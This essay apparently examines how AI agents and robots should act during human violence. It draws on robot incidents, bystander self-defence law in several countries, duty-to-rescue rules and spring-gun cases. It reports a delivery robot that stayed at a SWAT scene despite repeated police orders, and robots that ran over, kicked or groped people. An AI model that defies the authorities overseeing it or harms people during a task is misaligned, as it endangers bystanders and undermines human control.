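# How an AI agent should act when the humans around it are in violent conflict

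## What can a machine do when people near it start fighting?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions, through a robot body or through tools such as a phone line or a messaging account. Delivery robots already share city streets with the public, and the first humanoid robots for the home are on sale. Some of these machines will be present when people assault one another, brawl or clash with police. How an agent should act then is a question in AI ethics and governance that draws on the criminal law of self-defence, moral philosophy, the record of UN peacekeeping and experiments with human bystanders. The three competing answers are that the agent should stay impartial, defer to a legitimate authority, or back the person under attack.

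A delivery robot or household assistant encounters violence by accident, with equipment meant for other work. The question of what it can do is therefore separate from the debate over autonomous weapons, which concerns machines designed for combat.

### Robots at police scenes, and at one fight

In June 2026 a police SWAT team set off flash-bang explosives at the window of a home in Chandler, Arizona. Dot, a DoorDash delivery robot, was in the neighbourhood with a food order. Police ordered it to turn around as it approached, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026). Moritz reports in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* that it stayed despite repeated commands to leave the perimeter, until officers contacted the company and a technician loaded it onto a truck. DoorDash said the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting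 while the authorities managed the scene.

Both accounts can be true. DoorDash's product page describes Dot's architecture as "fail-safe", which in engineering means that it falls back to a safe state when something goes wrong. For a vehicle in traffic, that usually means stopping, but the officers in Chandler wanted the robot gone. According to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025), Dot is five feet tall and weighs 350 pounds, so it is a considerable obstacle even when stationary.

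A similar incident, without explosives, happened in Hollywood in April 2026. Two sidewalk delivery robots, apparently from Serve Robotics, came face to face beside police officers, firefighters and paramedics who were attending to a man in what looked like a mental health crisis. According to Landymore's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, one robot backed out after half a minute. The other stood less than a foot from the group for about three minutes and left only after the responders had wheeled the man away on a stretcher. A bystander who filmed it said that police would have arrested him for going that close.

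The software is not always at fault. In September 2022 a Serve robot crossed the yellow tape around a suspected shooting at Hollywood High School and rolled past a group of officers. The company told Gizmodo (*Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*) that its robots were supposed to reroute at barrier tape, but the robot's human supervisor had wrongly believed someone was waving it through. A cameraman had lifted the tape. Some such episodes do no damage. In November 2025 a Waymo driverless taxi carried a passenger through a high-risk felony arrest in Los Angeles. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) reports that police had not yet blocked off traffic and that the car did not change their tactics. Waymo said the car was near the scene for 15 seconds or less.

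In all four cases the police had already arrived, and the robot only got in the way. A 2019 case is more relevant because a bystander asked a robot for help during a fight. The robot, a Knightscope K5 security machine with the word "POLICE" on its body, was patrolling a park near Los Angeles. A woman who saw the fight break out pressed its emergency button several times. Gizmodo reported that the machine played a message telling her to step out of the way and continued along its route, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean. Somebody else called 911, and fifteen minutes later a woman from the fight left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head. Futurism's *The robot told the woman calling for help* reports that the robot had no means of summoning officers. Its markings and button had led a bystander to rely on a function that did not exist, which is arguably worse than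 having no robot there.

A person who did what Dot did could be charged with obstruction or with failing to obey a lawful order. Moritz points out that obstruction of justice requires criminal intent, which a robot does not have, but that someone who deliberately programmed or ordered the robot to interfere could be charged, with the robot as the tool. Officers may disable a machine that gets in their way. If the machine hurts someone, the company behind it may be liable in civil law, for example for negligent supervision. Responsibility therefore falls on people, and often on the robot's principals, the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow (its developer, owner and user).

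### Eight responses, from leaving to injuring

An agent near a fight can do more than stop or carry on. The table lists its options from least to most force used on the people present. One of them, interposition, means placing a body or a barrier between people who are fighting, without striking any of them.

| Response | Chatbot or voice assistant | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
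| Leave | Can end the conversation | Yes, if its route is clear | Yes |
| Stay still | Can fall silent | Yes, though it may block a path | Yes, with the same risk |
| Record | Text, or sound if it has a microphone | Yes, with its cameras | Yes, with its cameras |
| Speak or sound an alarm | Yes, to whoever is reading or listening | Yes, with a speaker or siren | Yes, with a speaker |
| Call for help | Only with a phone or messaging tool | Only with a link to a person or an emergency line | Only with such a link |
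| Interpose | No | Yes, clumsily | Yes, if it keeps its balance |
| Restrain | No | Hardly, without arms | In principle |
| Injure | Not with a body of its own | Yes, by collision | Yes |

The list is ordered only by how much force each option uses. Leaving uses the least, but it may be the worst option for a person who is losing a fight and has nobody else to turn to. A chatbot can't physically intervene, but by calling for help it may do more good than a humanoid robot that can.

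Working security robots operate in the middle of the range. Undaunted, a company in Atlanta, stations robotic dogs at apartment complexes. WSB-TV showed one facing two suspected burglars with the words "This area is restricted. Move away! Get back!", and the two teenagers ran. At another complex, a man who had forced his way in left as soon as the dog appeared and the alarm sounded, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments*. These results are encouraging for loud warnings, but intruders have good reason to run once somebody notices them, while two people in a fight may not even hear the alarm.

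People make the decisions in that system. WSB-TV reported that when someone broke into cars at an Atlanta complex in May 2026, the company's staff saw it on camera, called the police and sent the robots, and an operator then helped officers identify the suspect, a 15-year-old. Hoodline (2026), describing what appears to be the same break-in, says one of the robots alerted the police. News reports often credit a machine in this way with something its operator did. The operator can be far away. The one who watches over "Beth", a robotic dog at another Atlanta complex, is in Bogotá, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*. Undaunted's founder told a local station that the company will never put "offensive weapons" on its robots.

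A robot can hurt someone without a weapon. The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* describes a police robot in Lubbock that ran over a man who had been shooting from a hotel room. Dot, a robot built to deliver takeaway food, can reach 20 miles an hour. At that speed, the 350-pound robot has roughly four times the kinetic energy of an 80-kilogram adult running at six metres a second.

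It is harder to establish what a humanoid can do, because much of the evidence is video. In October 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree released a promotional film in which its H2-X fights off an intruder and pulls a pedestrian out of traffic. *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the film never shows whether an operator was steering the robot, and that there is no price or delivery date. A month earlier, a clip from a Russian electronics shop had spread online in which a humanoid appears to kick a man who has just pushed it. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, by Ameesha S, reports that some viewers called the kick self-defence and others suspected remote control. After another robot groped a 16-year-old girl, German police confiscated it and began to investigate whether young men had been controlling it, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot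 that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026).

The humanoid robot closest to ordinary household use is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs about $20,000, and as of October 2026 a human operator steers it using a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Its hands have tactile sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can manage everyday chores. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, lists the manufacturer's figures as a body weight of about 30 kilograms and an arm payload of about 8 kilograms. An adult pulling hard can easily exceed that load and could probably knock the robot over, so NEO could stand between two people briefly but could not reliably hold either of them.

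### Three answers, and what each leaves open

The aggressor is the person whose unlawful force, or threat of it, makes defence necessary. The defender is the person who uses force against an aggressor, or has the right to. Anyone else present is a third party, as is the robot when it arrives.

The difference between neutrality and impartiality matters here, though people often use the words interchangeably. Neutrality means neither helping nor hindering any side, whatever the sides do. Impartiality means applying the same rules to every side, which can require acting against whichever side breaks them. A football referee who sends a player off is impartial but not neutral, because the decision leaves one team a player short. A robot could likewise be impartial in calling the police on anyone who draws a weapon, but the call would work against that person.

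A robot also can't easily stay neutral by doing nothing. If it freezes in a doorway, it may trap someone who is trying to get out, and if it leaves, it may take the only working phone with it. A robot can take sides without touching anyone, for example by calling for help when its owner is losing but quietly leaving the room when its owner is winning.

An impartial agent can therefore take almost any action in the table. It might leave every fight, whoever is in it, or it might tell both sides to stop, put itself between them, or take a weapon from whoever holds one.

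Deference allows an equally wide range of responses. A legitimate authority is a person or body with a recognised and accountable right to command or to use force in the situation. A police officer at the scene is a clear example, although officers can also be one side of the fight. An agent that defers would have left the street in Chandler when told to, and it would wait for instructions from an emergency dispatcher. If an officer ordered it to hold a suspect down, it would move from the gentlest response in the table nearly to the most forceful under the same principle. Some of its principals may have no such authority, because buying a machine does not give the buyer the right to direct force at other people.

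An agent can back the defender without violence, for example by telling the dispatcher who attacked whom, shouting a warning, or unlocking a door so that the defender can escape. It could also go further and seize the aggressor. For humans, the legal rule of defence of others justifies or excuses force that protects another person. Its main limits are necessity (no less harmful means would have stopped the attack) and proportionality (the defensive harm is not excessive for the harm it prevents).

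The choice among the three answers settles which side, if any, the agent's conduct should favour and who decides that, but it leaves the level of force open. Calling for help fits all three answers in most circumstances, but the K5 in the park could not do it.

### The kitchen case

The three answers are hard to apply in the following hypothetical case. A home robot enters a kitchen and finds two adults struggling over a knife. One of them owns the robot, and each shouts for its help against the other. The robot did not see how the struggle began, and the person holding the knife may be the one who was attacked. The robot runs on its own software. If an operator in a headset controlled it, as with NEO in 2026, that person would have to decide while watching through the robot's cameras, and would know no more than the robot about how the fight began.

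The robot can't back the defender until it knows which person that is, and the most visible clue may be misleading. The person holding the knife could be the attacker, but could just as easily be someone who just took it from the attacker, or who picked it up because the other person is far stronger.

An impartial rule such as "take the weapon from whoever has it" spares the robot from guessing who the aggressor is, but it can still endanger the victim. If the person holding the weapon is the defender, the robot disarms the victim in front of the aggressor. Standing between the two people carries a milder version of the same risk, because the robot may also block the victim's way to the door. Leaving avoids both mistakes, but it leaves the weaker person alone with the other.

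A robot that defers to people has an owner in the kitchen but no obvious authority to defer to. The owner is a principal, but may also be the aggressor. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gives the price of NEO as $20,000 outright or $499 a month, so the "owner" may be a subscriber, and the other person in the kitchen may be paying half. An emergency dispatcher has a better claim to give orders, but has only two voices accusing each other and whatever the robot can describe to go on, and a struggle over a knife can be over before an officer reaches the door.

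## When does the law let a bystander use force to protect someone else?

A human who walked in on the struggle over the knife would face the same puzzle as the robot, but could rely on well-developed law. In England, Germany and the United States, a bystander may use force to protect a stranger on roughly the same terms as the stranger could use it in self-defence. According to *§ 19.01 General Rule* (2022), part of Carolina Academic Press' textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*, this right originally covered only people protecting a relative, a spouse, or someone they employed or worked for.

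### The conditions for using force

A bystander may use force to protect someone only if a person is making or threatening an unlawful attack. Section 32 of the *German Criminal Code*, in Gesetze im Internet's official English translation, covers action necessary to avert "a present unlawful attack on oneself or another". The word "unlawful" excludes many struggles that look like attacks from a distance. A police officer pinning down a suspect may be making a lawful arrest, and so may a member of the public. The CPS's *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, lists the conditions for a citizen's arrest. The offence must be "indictable", meaning that a Crown Court can try it. There must be reasonable grounds to think the arrest necessary, for instance to stop the suspect from hurting someone or running off, and it must not be reasonably practical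 for a constable to make it.

Someone who hits back at an attacker is normally using lawful force too, so a bystander who drags the defender away is restraining the person who was acting lawfully instead of the attacker.

The attack must also be happening or about to happen. *Model Penal Code section 3.04* requires that force be "immediately necessary" against unlawful force "on the present occasion". (The Model Penal Code is a model statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962 for states to copy.) That wording concerns when the defender has to act, which can be before the blow would land. If a man locks the only door and goes to look for a knife, the stabbing may be minutes away, but the last chance to prevent it may be now. The CPS guidance confirms that nobody has to wait to be hit first. The right to use defensive force ends when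 the attack ends. Bystanders often arrive at the end of an attack, so they risk using force after that right has ended.

Under the necessity requirement, a punch is unlawful if shouting or opening a door would be enough to protect the victim. Legal systems differ on whether retreating counts as one of these milder means. In England, under section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, the possibility of retreat is only one factor in deciding whether the force was reasonable. The Model Penal Code forbids deadly force when a person knows they can retreat in complete safety, though they generally don't have to retreat from their own home. A rescuer's own retreat usually wouldn't help the victim, so the code adapts the rule. In Hawaii's version, a rescuer who knows the victim would be completely safe by leaving must first try to get them to leave. Neither of them has to retreat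 from the other's home any more than from their own.

Even necessary force must be proportionate. Breaking someone's skull may be the only way to stop him from slapping a stranger, but it is still too much. The Model Penal Code reserves deadly force for threats of death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or forced sex. Section 76 has no such list. It excludes any force that was disproportionate in the circumstances as the accused believed them to be. It also allows for panic, because a person acting for a legitimate purpose may be unable to "weigh to a nicety" how much force the situation needs. The resulting injury is a poor guide to whether the force was reasonable. The CPS warns prosecutors that reasonable force can kill, and that a minor injury may be "simple good fortune".

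The last condition concerns what the rescuer believed. Under section 76, a court judges the force on the facts as the accused believed them to be, whether they were defending themselves or someone else. If a man honestly mistakes a toy gun for a real one, the jury still decides whether his response would have been reasonable against a real gun. The accused can't rely on a mistake caused by voluntary drunkenness, which matters in fights outside bars.

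### Two mistaken rescuers

Courts have disagreed most about a rescuer who mistakes who the victim is but otherwise acts properly. Under the older "alter ego" rule, the rescuer has only the rights of the person rescued. If that person had no right to fight back, the rescuer is guilty, no matter how much that person looked like the victim. According to Carolina Academic Press' textbook, most American jurisdictions once followed this rule.

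The leading example is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Young* (1962). Two plainclothes detectives, Driscoll and Murphy, found McGriff arguing with a motorist in a midtown Manhattan street. McGriff refused to move out of the traffic, and a crowd gathered. Driscoll identified himself and arrested McGriff, who resisted. Gerald Young came out of the crowd and punched Murphy about the head. Driscoll injured a kneecap when Young fell on him.

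Young described a different scene. He said he saw two white men of 45 or 50 pulling at a black youth of about 18, who was crying and whose trousers they had nearly pulled off. He knew none of them, and he admitted that he didn't know what had happened earlier and hadn't asked anyone.

The trial court convicted him of third-degree assault. An intermediate court threw out the conviction, and the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, restored it by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that the right to defend another person should ordinarily be no greater than that person's own right of self-defence. McGriff was under lawful arrest and had no right to resist, so Young had no right to defend him. Young's mistake made no difference, because the offence required only that he meant to strike the blow. The majority thought a more forgiving policy "would not be conducive to an orderly society".

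Judge Froessel pointed out in his dissent that New York already had a statute that excused a person who killed in defence of another under a reasonable mistake. The majority's ruling was therefore odd, because it denied Young, who had only thrown punches, a defence that he could have raised if he had killed the detective. Froessel also argued that a person who reasonably misreads the facts has no guilty mind, and that the ruling would deter people from helping fellow citizens in danger. He would have sent the case back rather than acquit Young outright, because he thought the lower court still had to decide whether Young's belief was reasonable and so one he "had the right to believe".

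The main argument for the alter ego rule is that it protects plain-clothes police from well-meaning strangers who might attack them during lawful arrests. This is a serious concern, but the rule addresses it poorly. A bystander who sincerely believes he is seeing two thugs beat a boy doesn't know that they are detectives, so the threat of punishment can't deter him from intervening without also making him more reluctant to defend real victims.

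New York has since abandoned the rule. Section 35.15 of its Penal Law, which the casebook chapter *Self Defense & Other Justifications* reprints, lets a person use force to the extent that he or she "reasonably believes" it necessary to defend a third person. Young could now argue that his belief was reasonable, though he might still lose because he hit a man without asking any questions. According to Carolina Academic Press, an overwhelming majority of American jurisdictions now judge the rescuer by how the situation reasonably appeared, largely because of the Model Penal Code.

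English law is more lenient still. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1983, a man called Mason saw a youth seize a woman's handbag. Mason caught the youth, knocked him down and twisted his arm behind his back, intending, he said, to take him to a police station. Gladstone Williams, who was on a passing bus, had not seen the theft. By his account, he saw Mason dragging the youth along and hitting him repeatedly, so he got off and asked what Mason was doing. Mason said he was arresting the youth for mugging and falsely claimed to be a police officer, but he could not produce a warrant card. In the struggle that followed, Williams punched Mason, who was left with facial injuries, loosened teeth and bleeding gums.

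The trial judge told the jury that Williams needed reasonable grounds for his belief, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, as the case summary *R v Gladstone Williams (1984) 78 Cr. App. R. 276* records. The prosecution has to rule out a genuine mistake. The accused can rely on a genuine belief even if it was unreasonable, though the jury may doubt that anyone held a wildly unreasonable one. Parliament wrote this test into section 76 in 2008.

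Under the alter ego rule, Williams would have been guilty if Mason was using no more force than a lawful arrest required. Williams had checked more carefully than Young. He asked what was going on, and the one claim he could test, that Mason was a policeman, turned out to be false. His questions would help him a great deal under New York's present law, but in England they matter only as evidence that he was sincere.

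That is a weakness in the English rule, because a rescuer can be sincere without checking the facts, and his sincerity doesn't protect the person he hits. Someone who assumes, out of prejudice, that the darker-skinned man in a fight must be the attacker may be sincere. Requiring the belief to be reasonable gives people a reason to check before they strike. English civil law does require this. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the House of Lords held that a defendant sued for damages can rely on a mistaken belief in self-defence only if it was reasonable as well as honest. A rescuer who makes an honest but unreasonable mistake can therefore commit no crime and still have to pay damages.

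### The American, English and German rules compared

Section 3.05 of the Model Penal Code extends the self-defence rule to rescuers who meet three conditions. The rescuer must have been allowed to use the same force if the same threat had been to himself. The person he is protecting must have a right to use that force, on the facts as the rescuer believes them to be. The rescuer must also believe that his intervention is necessary. New Jersey adopted all three conditions, but Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) shows that it requires the rescuer's beliefs in the second and third to be reasonable. The Model Penal Code instead covers careless rescuers in a separate section, which lets them keep their defence to crimes that require intent, but they can lose it for crimes that require only recklessness or negligence.

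The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-305* adds that the rescuer and victim need not have any relationship, and that the rule takes into account that some victims, such as infants or the infirm, are especially easy to hurt. A rescuer may be justified in using more force to stop someone from shoving an eighty-year-old than to stop the same shove against a healthy younger adult.

England has two overlapping rules. The common law covers defence of another person. Section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which the CPS quotes, allows "such force as is reasonable in the circumstances in the prevention of crime". An assault is a crime, so a rescuer can usually rely on either rule. Section 3 doesn't mention a victim, which makes it useful when nobody can tell who the victim is.

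German lawyers call the defence of another person *Nothilfe*, or emergency help. Section 32 contains no proportionality test, so on its wording a rescuer may do whatever is necessary to stop an unlawful attack, even if this hurts the attacker more than the attack would have hurt the victim. The traditional explanation is that the rescuer is upholding the legal order as well as protecting a person. But German courts refuse the defence in extreme cases, such as shooting someone to save a handful of fruit. Section 33 removes the penalty for a rescuer who goes too far out of "confusion, fear or fright". German scholars have studied such problems in great detail. *What U.S. Law Reformers Can Learn from Germany's Value-Explicit Approach to Self-Defense* describes one scholar's work on the subject, which runs to more than 152,000 words, while leading American and English textbooks give the mechanics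 of self-defence an average of 25 pages or fewer.

If Gladstone Williams had been tried in Germany, section 32 of the Criminal Code would not have covered him, because it requires a real attack and he only imagined one. In such cases, German courts generally acquit the defendant of any intentional offence and then ask whether the mistake was negligent.

| Rule | A rescuer who mistakes the defender for the aggressor | Limit on force | Retreat |
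|---|---|---|---|
| Alter ego rule, as in *Young* | Guilty, however reasonable the mistake | What the person rescued could lawfully use | As for the person rescued |
| Model Penal Code | Has a defence if honest, except to crimes of recklessness or negligence when the mistake was careless | Deadly force only against the gravest threats | Before deadly force, if it brings complete safety |
| New York today | Has a defence if the belief was reasonable | What seems reasonably necessary, with stricter limits on deadly force | Before deadly force, if it brings complete safety |
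| England and Wales | Has a defence if honest | Not disproportionate on the facts as believed | One factor among several |
| Germany | Not justified, but usually liable for negligence at most | What is necessary, short of extreme disproportion | No general duty |

### Fights without a clear aggressor

Most of these rules assume one attacker and one victim, but many fights don't fit that pattern. When two people agree to fight, both generally act unlawfully. The CPS quotes the judgment in *R v Balogun*, which denies self-defence to a man who started the fight or "volunteered for it", even for the blows he throws to ward off his opponent. A friend who joins in on one side is then a third fighter. If one of the original two pulls a knife during a fist fight, the other may then be able to claim self-defence, because he now faces an attack he never agreed to.

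A bystander can still lawfully break up such a fight in England. Section 3 permits reasonable force to prevent either man's crime. The House of Lords also held in *Albert v Lavin* (1982) that any citizen who sees a breach of the peace may take reasonable steps to stop it. Neither rule requires the bystander to decide who started the fight. The bystander may pull both men apart, using the same restraint on each, which is as close as the criminal law comes to the impartial answer.

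An aggressor can also become a defender within the same fight. In New York, a person who started a fight regains the right of self-defence if they withdraw and make that clear to the opponent, but the opponent keeps attacking. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who provoked a fight loses only the right to use deadly force, and only if they provoked it "in the same encounter", intending to cause death or serious injury. In England, according to the CPS, even a man who set out to take revenge does not automatically lose the right of self-defence in the violence that follows.

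All this makes it dangerous to judge a fight by its last few seconds, but a rescuer may have nothing else to go on. In his dissent in *Young*, Judge Froessel cited an older New York Court of Appeals case, *People v. Maine*, in which the defendant found his brother fighting two men in the street, stepped in and stabbed one of them to death. The jury heard what the brother had said before the defendant arrived, which suggested that the brother was the aggressor. The Court of Appeals ruled that the jury should not have heard this, because the defendant's conduct had to be judged on the situation as he saw it when he arrived and afterwards. Sixty years later, in *Young*, the court refused to judge a rescuer who had thrown a punch by what he could see.

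The law can allow force even against an attacker who is not to blame, such as a person in a psychotic episode who swings a hammer at a stranger, or a small child who picks up a loaded gun. In a 2000 English case about conjoined twins, Lord Justice Ward imagined a six-year-old boy shooting at everyone in a school playground, and concluded that killing him to save the others would be lawful. In England, a rescuer who used force against a child under ten would have to rely on the common law, because section 3 covers only the prevention of crime and a child that young cannot commit one. The Model Penal Code reaches a similar result by treating an attacker's force as unlawful even when insanity or youth would excuse the attacker. German courts expect more restraint towards blameless attackers, including stepping aside where possible.

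Using force against someone who isn't attacking needs a stronger reason. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code, in the Gesetze im Internet translation, allows a person to harm someone else's interests in an emergency only if the interest being protected "substantially outweighs" the one harmed. Shoving an onlooker aside to reach someone who is being strangled would easily meet this test, but breaking the onlooker's arm might not.

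### When a bystander has to act

The rules so far permit a bystander to step in but don't require it. In England and most American states, a stranger who could stop a beating by making a phone call may lawfully walk past, because the common law imposes no general duty to rescue. The exceptions include parents, who must protect their young children, and spouses, who generally owe each other some protection. A person who has taken on the care of someone helpless can't simply abandon them. A duty can also come from a contract or from creating the danger. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English court convicted a level-crossing keeper of manslaughter after he left the gate open and a train hit a cart. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords held that a man who set a mattress alight with a cigarette had a duty to deal with the fire, rather than move to another room as he did.

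The CPS tells prosecutors to take special care in cases involving security guards, club doormen, pub landlords and transport staff, whose duties may require them to confront people. The ordinary rules on reasonable force still apply to them.

Under section 323c of Germany's criminal code, anyone who fails to give necessary help in an accident or emergency, when they could reasonably be expected to, faces up to a year in prison or a fine. This applies in particular to help that would not substantially endanger the helper or breach other important duties. Heinrich (2025) explains in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB* that a violent crime counts as an "accident" because it comes suddenly from the victim's point of view. Each person owes the most effective help they can reasonably give, so a trained nurse may owe more than a frightened teenager.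 It doesn't matter whether the help would have worked. Obstructing someone who is trying to help carries the same penalty.

The duty in section 323c is separate from the heavier responsibility that German law places on people in certain positions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2011) held that a business owner or manager can have a duty to prevent offences by subordinates, but only those connected with the business.

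France punishes inaction more severely. A Cour de cassation (2013) judgment distinguishes two offences in Article 223-6 of the penal code, failing to prevent a crime and failing to help a person in peril. The first applies to anyone who could prevent a serious crime, or a lesser offence against a person's bodily integrity, by acting immediately and without risk to themselves or others. Both carry up to five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government says the threat of punishment encourages people to help, while the law of self-defence, which also covers defending others, protects them when they do.

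A judgment of the Cour de cassation (2015), France's highest court for criminal cases, illustrates the duty. At about three in the morning on 5 August 1999, a group chased a young man down an alley. Between five and eight people kicked and punched him as he lay on the ground, and he died. Hocine X, as the court called him, had run after the attackers. The victim's group had beaten Hocine X badly the day before. He said he only wanted to see what would happen, and that the attack lasted less than a minute. He then left with the others.

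No court found that he had struck a blow, but the appeal court in Lyon convicted him of both offences and gave him a three-year suspended sentence. It said he could have stepped between the attackers and their victim, tried to reason with them, shouted to attract passers-by and the police, or got somebody else to help. It did not matter whether any of this would have succeeded. He argued that he could have expected another man from the victim's party, who was present, to help, but the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction.

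The list includes stepping between the attackers and the victim, which a bystander may reasonably find frightening when half a dozen people are kicking someone. But he did not have to do everything on the list. Shouting or calling the emergency services would probably have spared him the risk of prison, and might have brought help while the young man was still alive. American exceptions to the no-duty rule are similarly modest. Minnesota requires people to give reasonable assistance to someone in grave physical danger, and calling the police or medical services can be enough. In Vermont, the maximum fine for ignoring such a person is $100.

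### A human visitor in the kitchen

Suppose a friend of the owner walks into the kitchen and sees the two adults struggling over the knife. The danger is immediate, and because a knife can kill, even a lot of force against an actual attacker can be proportionate. The CPS accepts that a witness to continuing violence "may well be justified in using extreme force". Whether the visitor's use of force is lawful therefore depends mostly on who the visitor believes is attacking whom, and on whether something gentler would work.

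If the visitor takes the person with the knife for the attacker and wrenches their arm back, the visitor's liability depends on where it happens. In English criminal law, an honest belief is enough. In New York, the belief must also be reasonable, and a jury might be suspicious of a quick decision in the owner's favour because the visitor is the owner's friend. Under the alter ego rule, the visitor would be guilty of assault if the person with the knife turned out to be the defender. English law sometimes allows householders to use disproportionate force, as long as it isn't grossly so, but only against someone they believe is a trespasser. That would not help here, because both people in the fight may live there.

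A more cautious visitor may admit to not knowing who started the fight. The belief rule helps this visitor less than it seems to, because it excuses mistaken beliefs and the visitor has not formed a belief about either person. In England, a visitor who believes that one of the two is about to stab the other could still rely on section 3 and use reasonable force to separate them or take the knife away. But less force counts as reasonable when the person it is used on may be the victim. Holding a wrist for a few seconds is easier to justify than a blow to the head, and letting go of the knife-holder's opponent at the wrong moment could get somebody killed.

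The visitor could also leave. In England or New York that would normally be lawful, unless the visitor was, for example, a parent of a child in the room or a paid carer for one of the adults. In Germany or France, leaving without calling for help could be a crime. Neither country's law would normally require an unarmed visitor to reach for the blade, and calling the police from the hallway would usually be enough.

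## Does it matter that the defender is a machine?

The human visitor's legal position depended largely on what the visitor believed about the two people struggling over the knife. A robot in the same kitchen can't be a defendant, because in law it is property. If it seizes somebody's wrist, a court has to decide which person is legally responsible and whose beliefs count.

### A robot has no defence of its own

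A person who reasonably fears that a robot is about to hurt them may be entitled to destroy it, even if the threat is fairly minor. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, base this conclusion on American law, under which a robot has no right to preserve itself. In one of their examples, a robot quietly follows a tired person walking home at night, keeping what it calculates to be a safe distance, then speeds up to overtake. The robot has done nothing unreasonable, but the frightened person may be justified in attacking it.

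Most people understand what a stranger is doing when he steps between two fighters with his palms out, but few could say what a robot is trying to do when it grabs someone. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that self-defence should be easier to justify against a robot than against a person. This is awkward for a robot that breaks up fights, because a passer-by who sees it holding a man down might lawfully smash it, even if the man is the attacker.

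People can still use robots as tools for defending others. In Dallas in 2016, police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman with it. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. An operator controlled the robot throughout, so a commentary from the Future of Life Institute treats setting off the bomb as legally the same as a sniper pulling a trigger. Joh is less sure. In Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, she points out that the rules on police force assume a human judging an immediate threat, and asks what they mean when the officers are far from the suspect.

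A robot that acts on its own software is a harder case. Its owner may be asleep upstairs and have no belief about the fight. The engineers decided months earlier how sure the robot must be before it touches anyone, and they had never heard of these two people. In that case, a court applying the English test of honest belief has no human belief about the fight to assess. It could instead look at an earlier moment, such as when the owner switched on a protective mode or when the company released the software. Courts have done something similar in cases about a much simpler machine.

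### The spring-gun cases

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to fire at whoever opens a door or trips a wire. In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after stepping on a wire. After a public outcry, Parliament made it a crime in 1827 to set one with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, although people could still use them at night to protect their homes.

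The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The Brineys owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They boarded up the windows and put up signs, then tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Mr Briney first aimed the gun at stomach height, but lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. He admitted the theft and paid a $50 fine. A jury nevertheless awarded him $30,000 against the Brineys, and the court upheld the award.

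The majority reasoned that a landowner "cannot do indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he could not do in person. Mr Briney could not lawfully have shot a man to protect some jars if he had been in the bedroom, so he could not set a gun to do it. On this approach, using a machine does not change the owner's rights. The trial judge had told the jury that a spring gun could be justified against an intruder who was committing a violent felony or endangering human life. That exception would fit a robot that pulled a knife-wielding attacker off his victim better than it fits a shotgun rigged in a farmhouse.

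Three years later, the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) rejected the exception for criminal cases. Don Ceballos had rigged a pistol to his garage door after someone tried to force the lock. It shot an unarmed 16-year-old in the face while Ceballos was out. He argued that he would have been entitled to shoot a burglar himself. The court disagreed because nobody else was in the building for the boy to endanger. It also objected to judging the owner as if he had been present. If he had been there, he might have seen that the burglar was an unarmed boy, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". The exception would also make guilt a matter of luck, since a man who set a trap would be innocent if an armed robber opened the door and guilty if a child did.

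The court's point about luck applies to a robot maker too. Suppose a company sells a robot that grabs anyone holding a knife over another person. If the law judged the company only by whether the robot happened to grab the right person, its engineers could not know at release whether their product was lawful. A more workable test would be based on what they knew then, including how often the robot picked the wrong person, how badly it could hurt them, and whether a gentler design would have protected victims just as well. That test resembles the ordinary law of negligence more than the law of self-defence.

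The owner's intent is another difficulty. The dissenting judge in *Katko* complained that the jury had never properly considered whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone, since both said they had only wanted to scare intruders. That question now matters less in Iowa, because the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap that is meant for a person and could cause serious injury, even if nobody springs it.

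### Can a robot with better perception escape the comparison?

Joh argues in *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017) that security robots differ from spring guns because they can distinguish between people. A shotgun on a wire fires at whoever opens the door, but a robot with cameras and suitable software might recognise a firefighter or a child and not fire. Meyerowitz's *the Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (2019) also connects the Iowa case with security robots.

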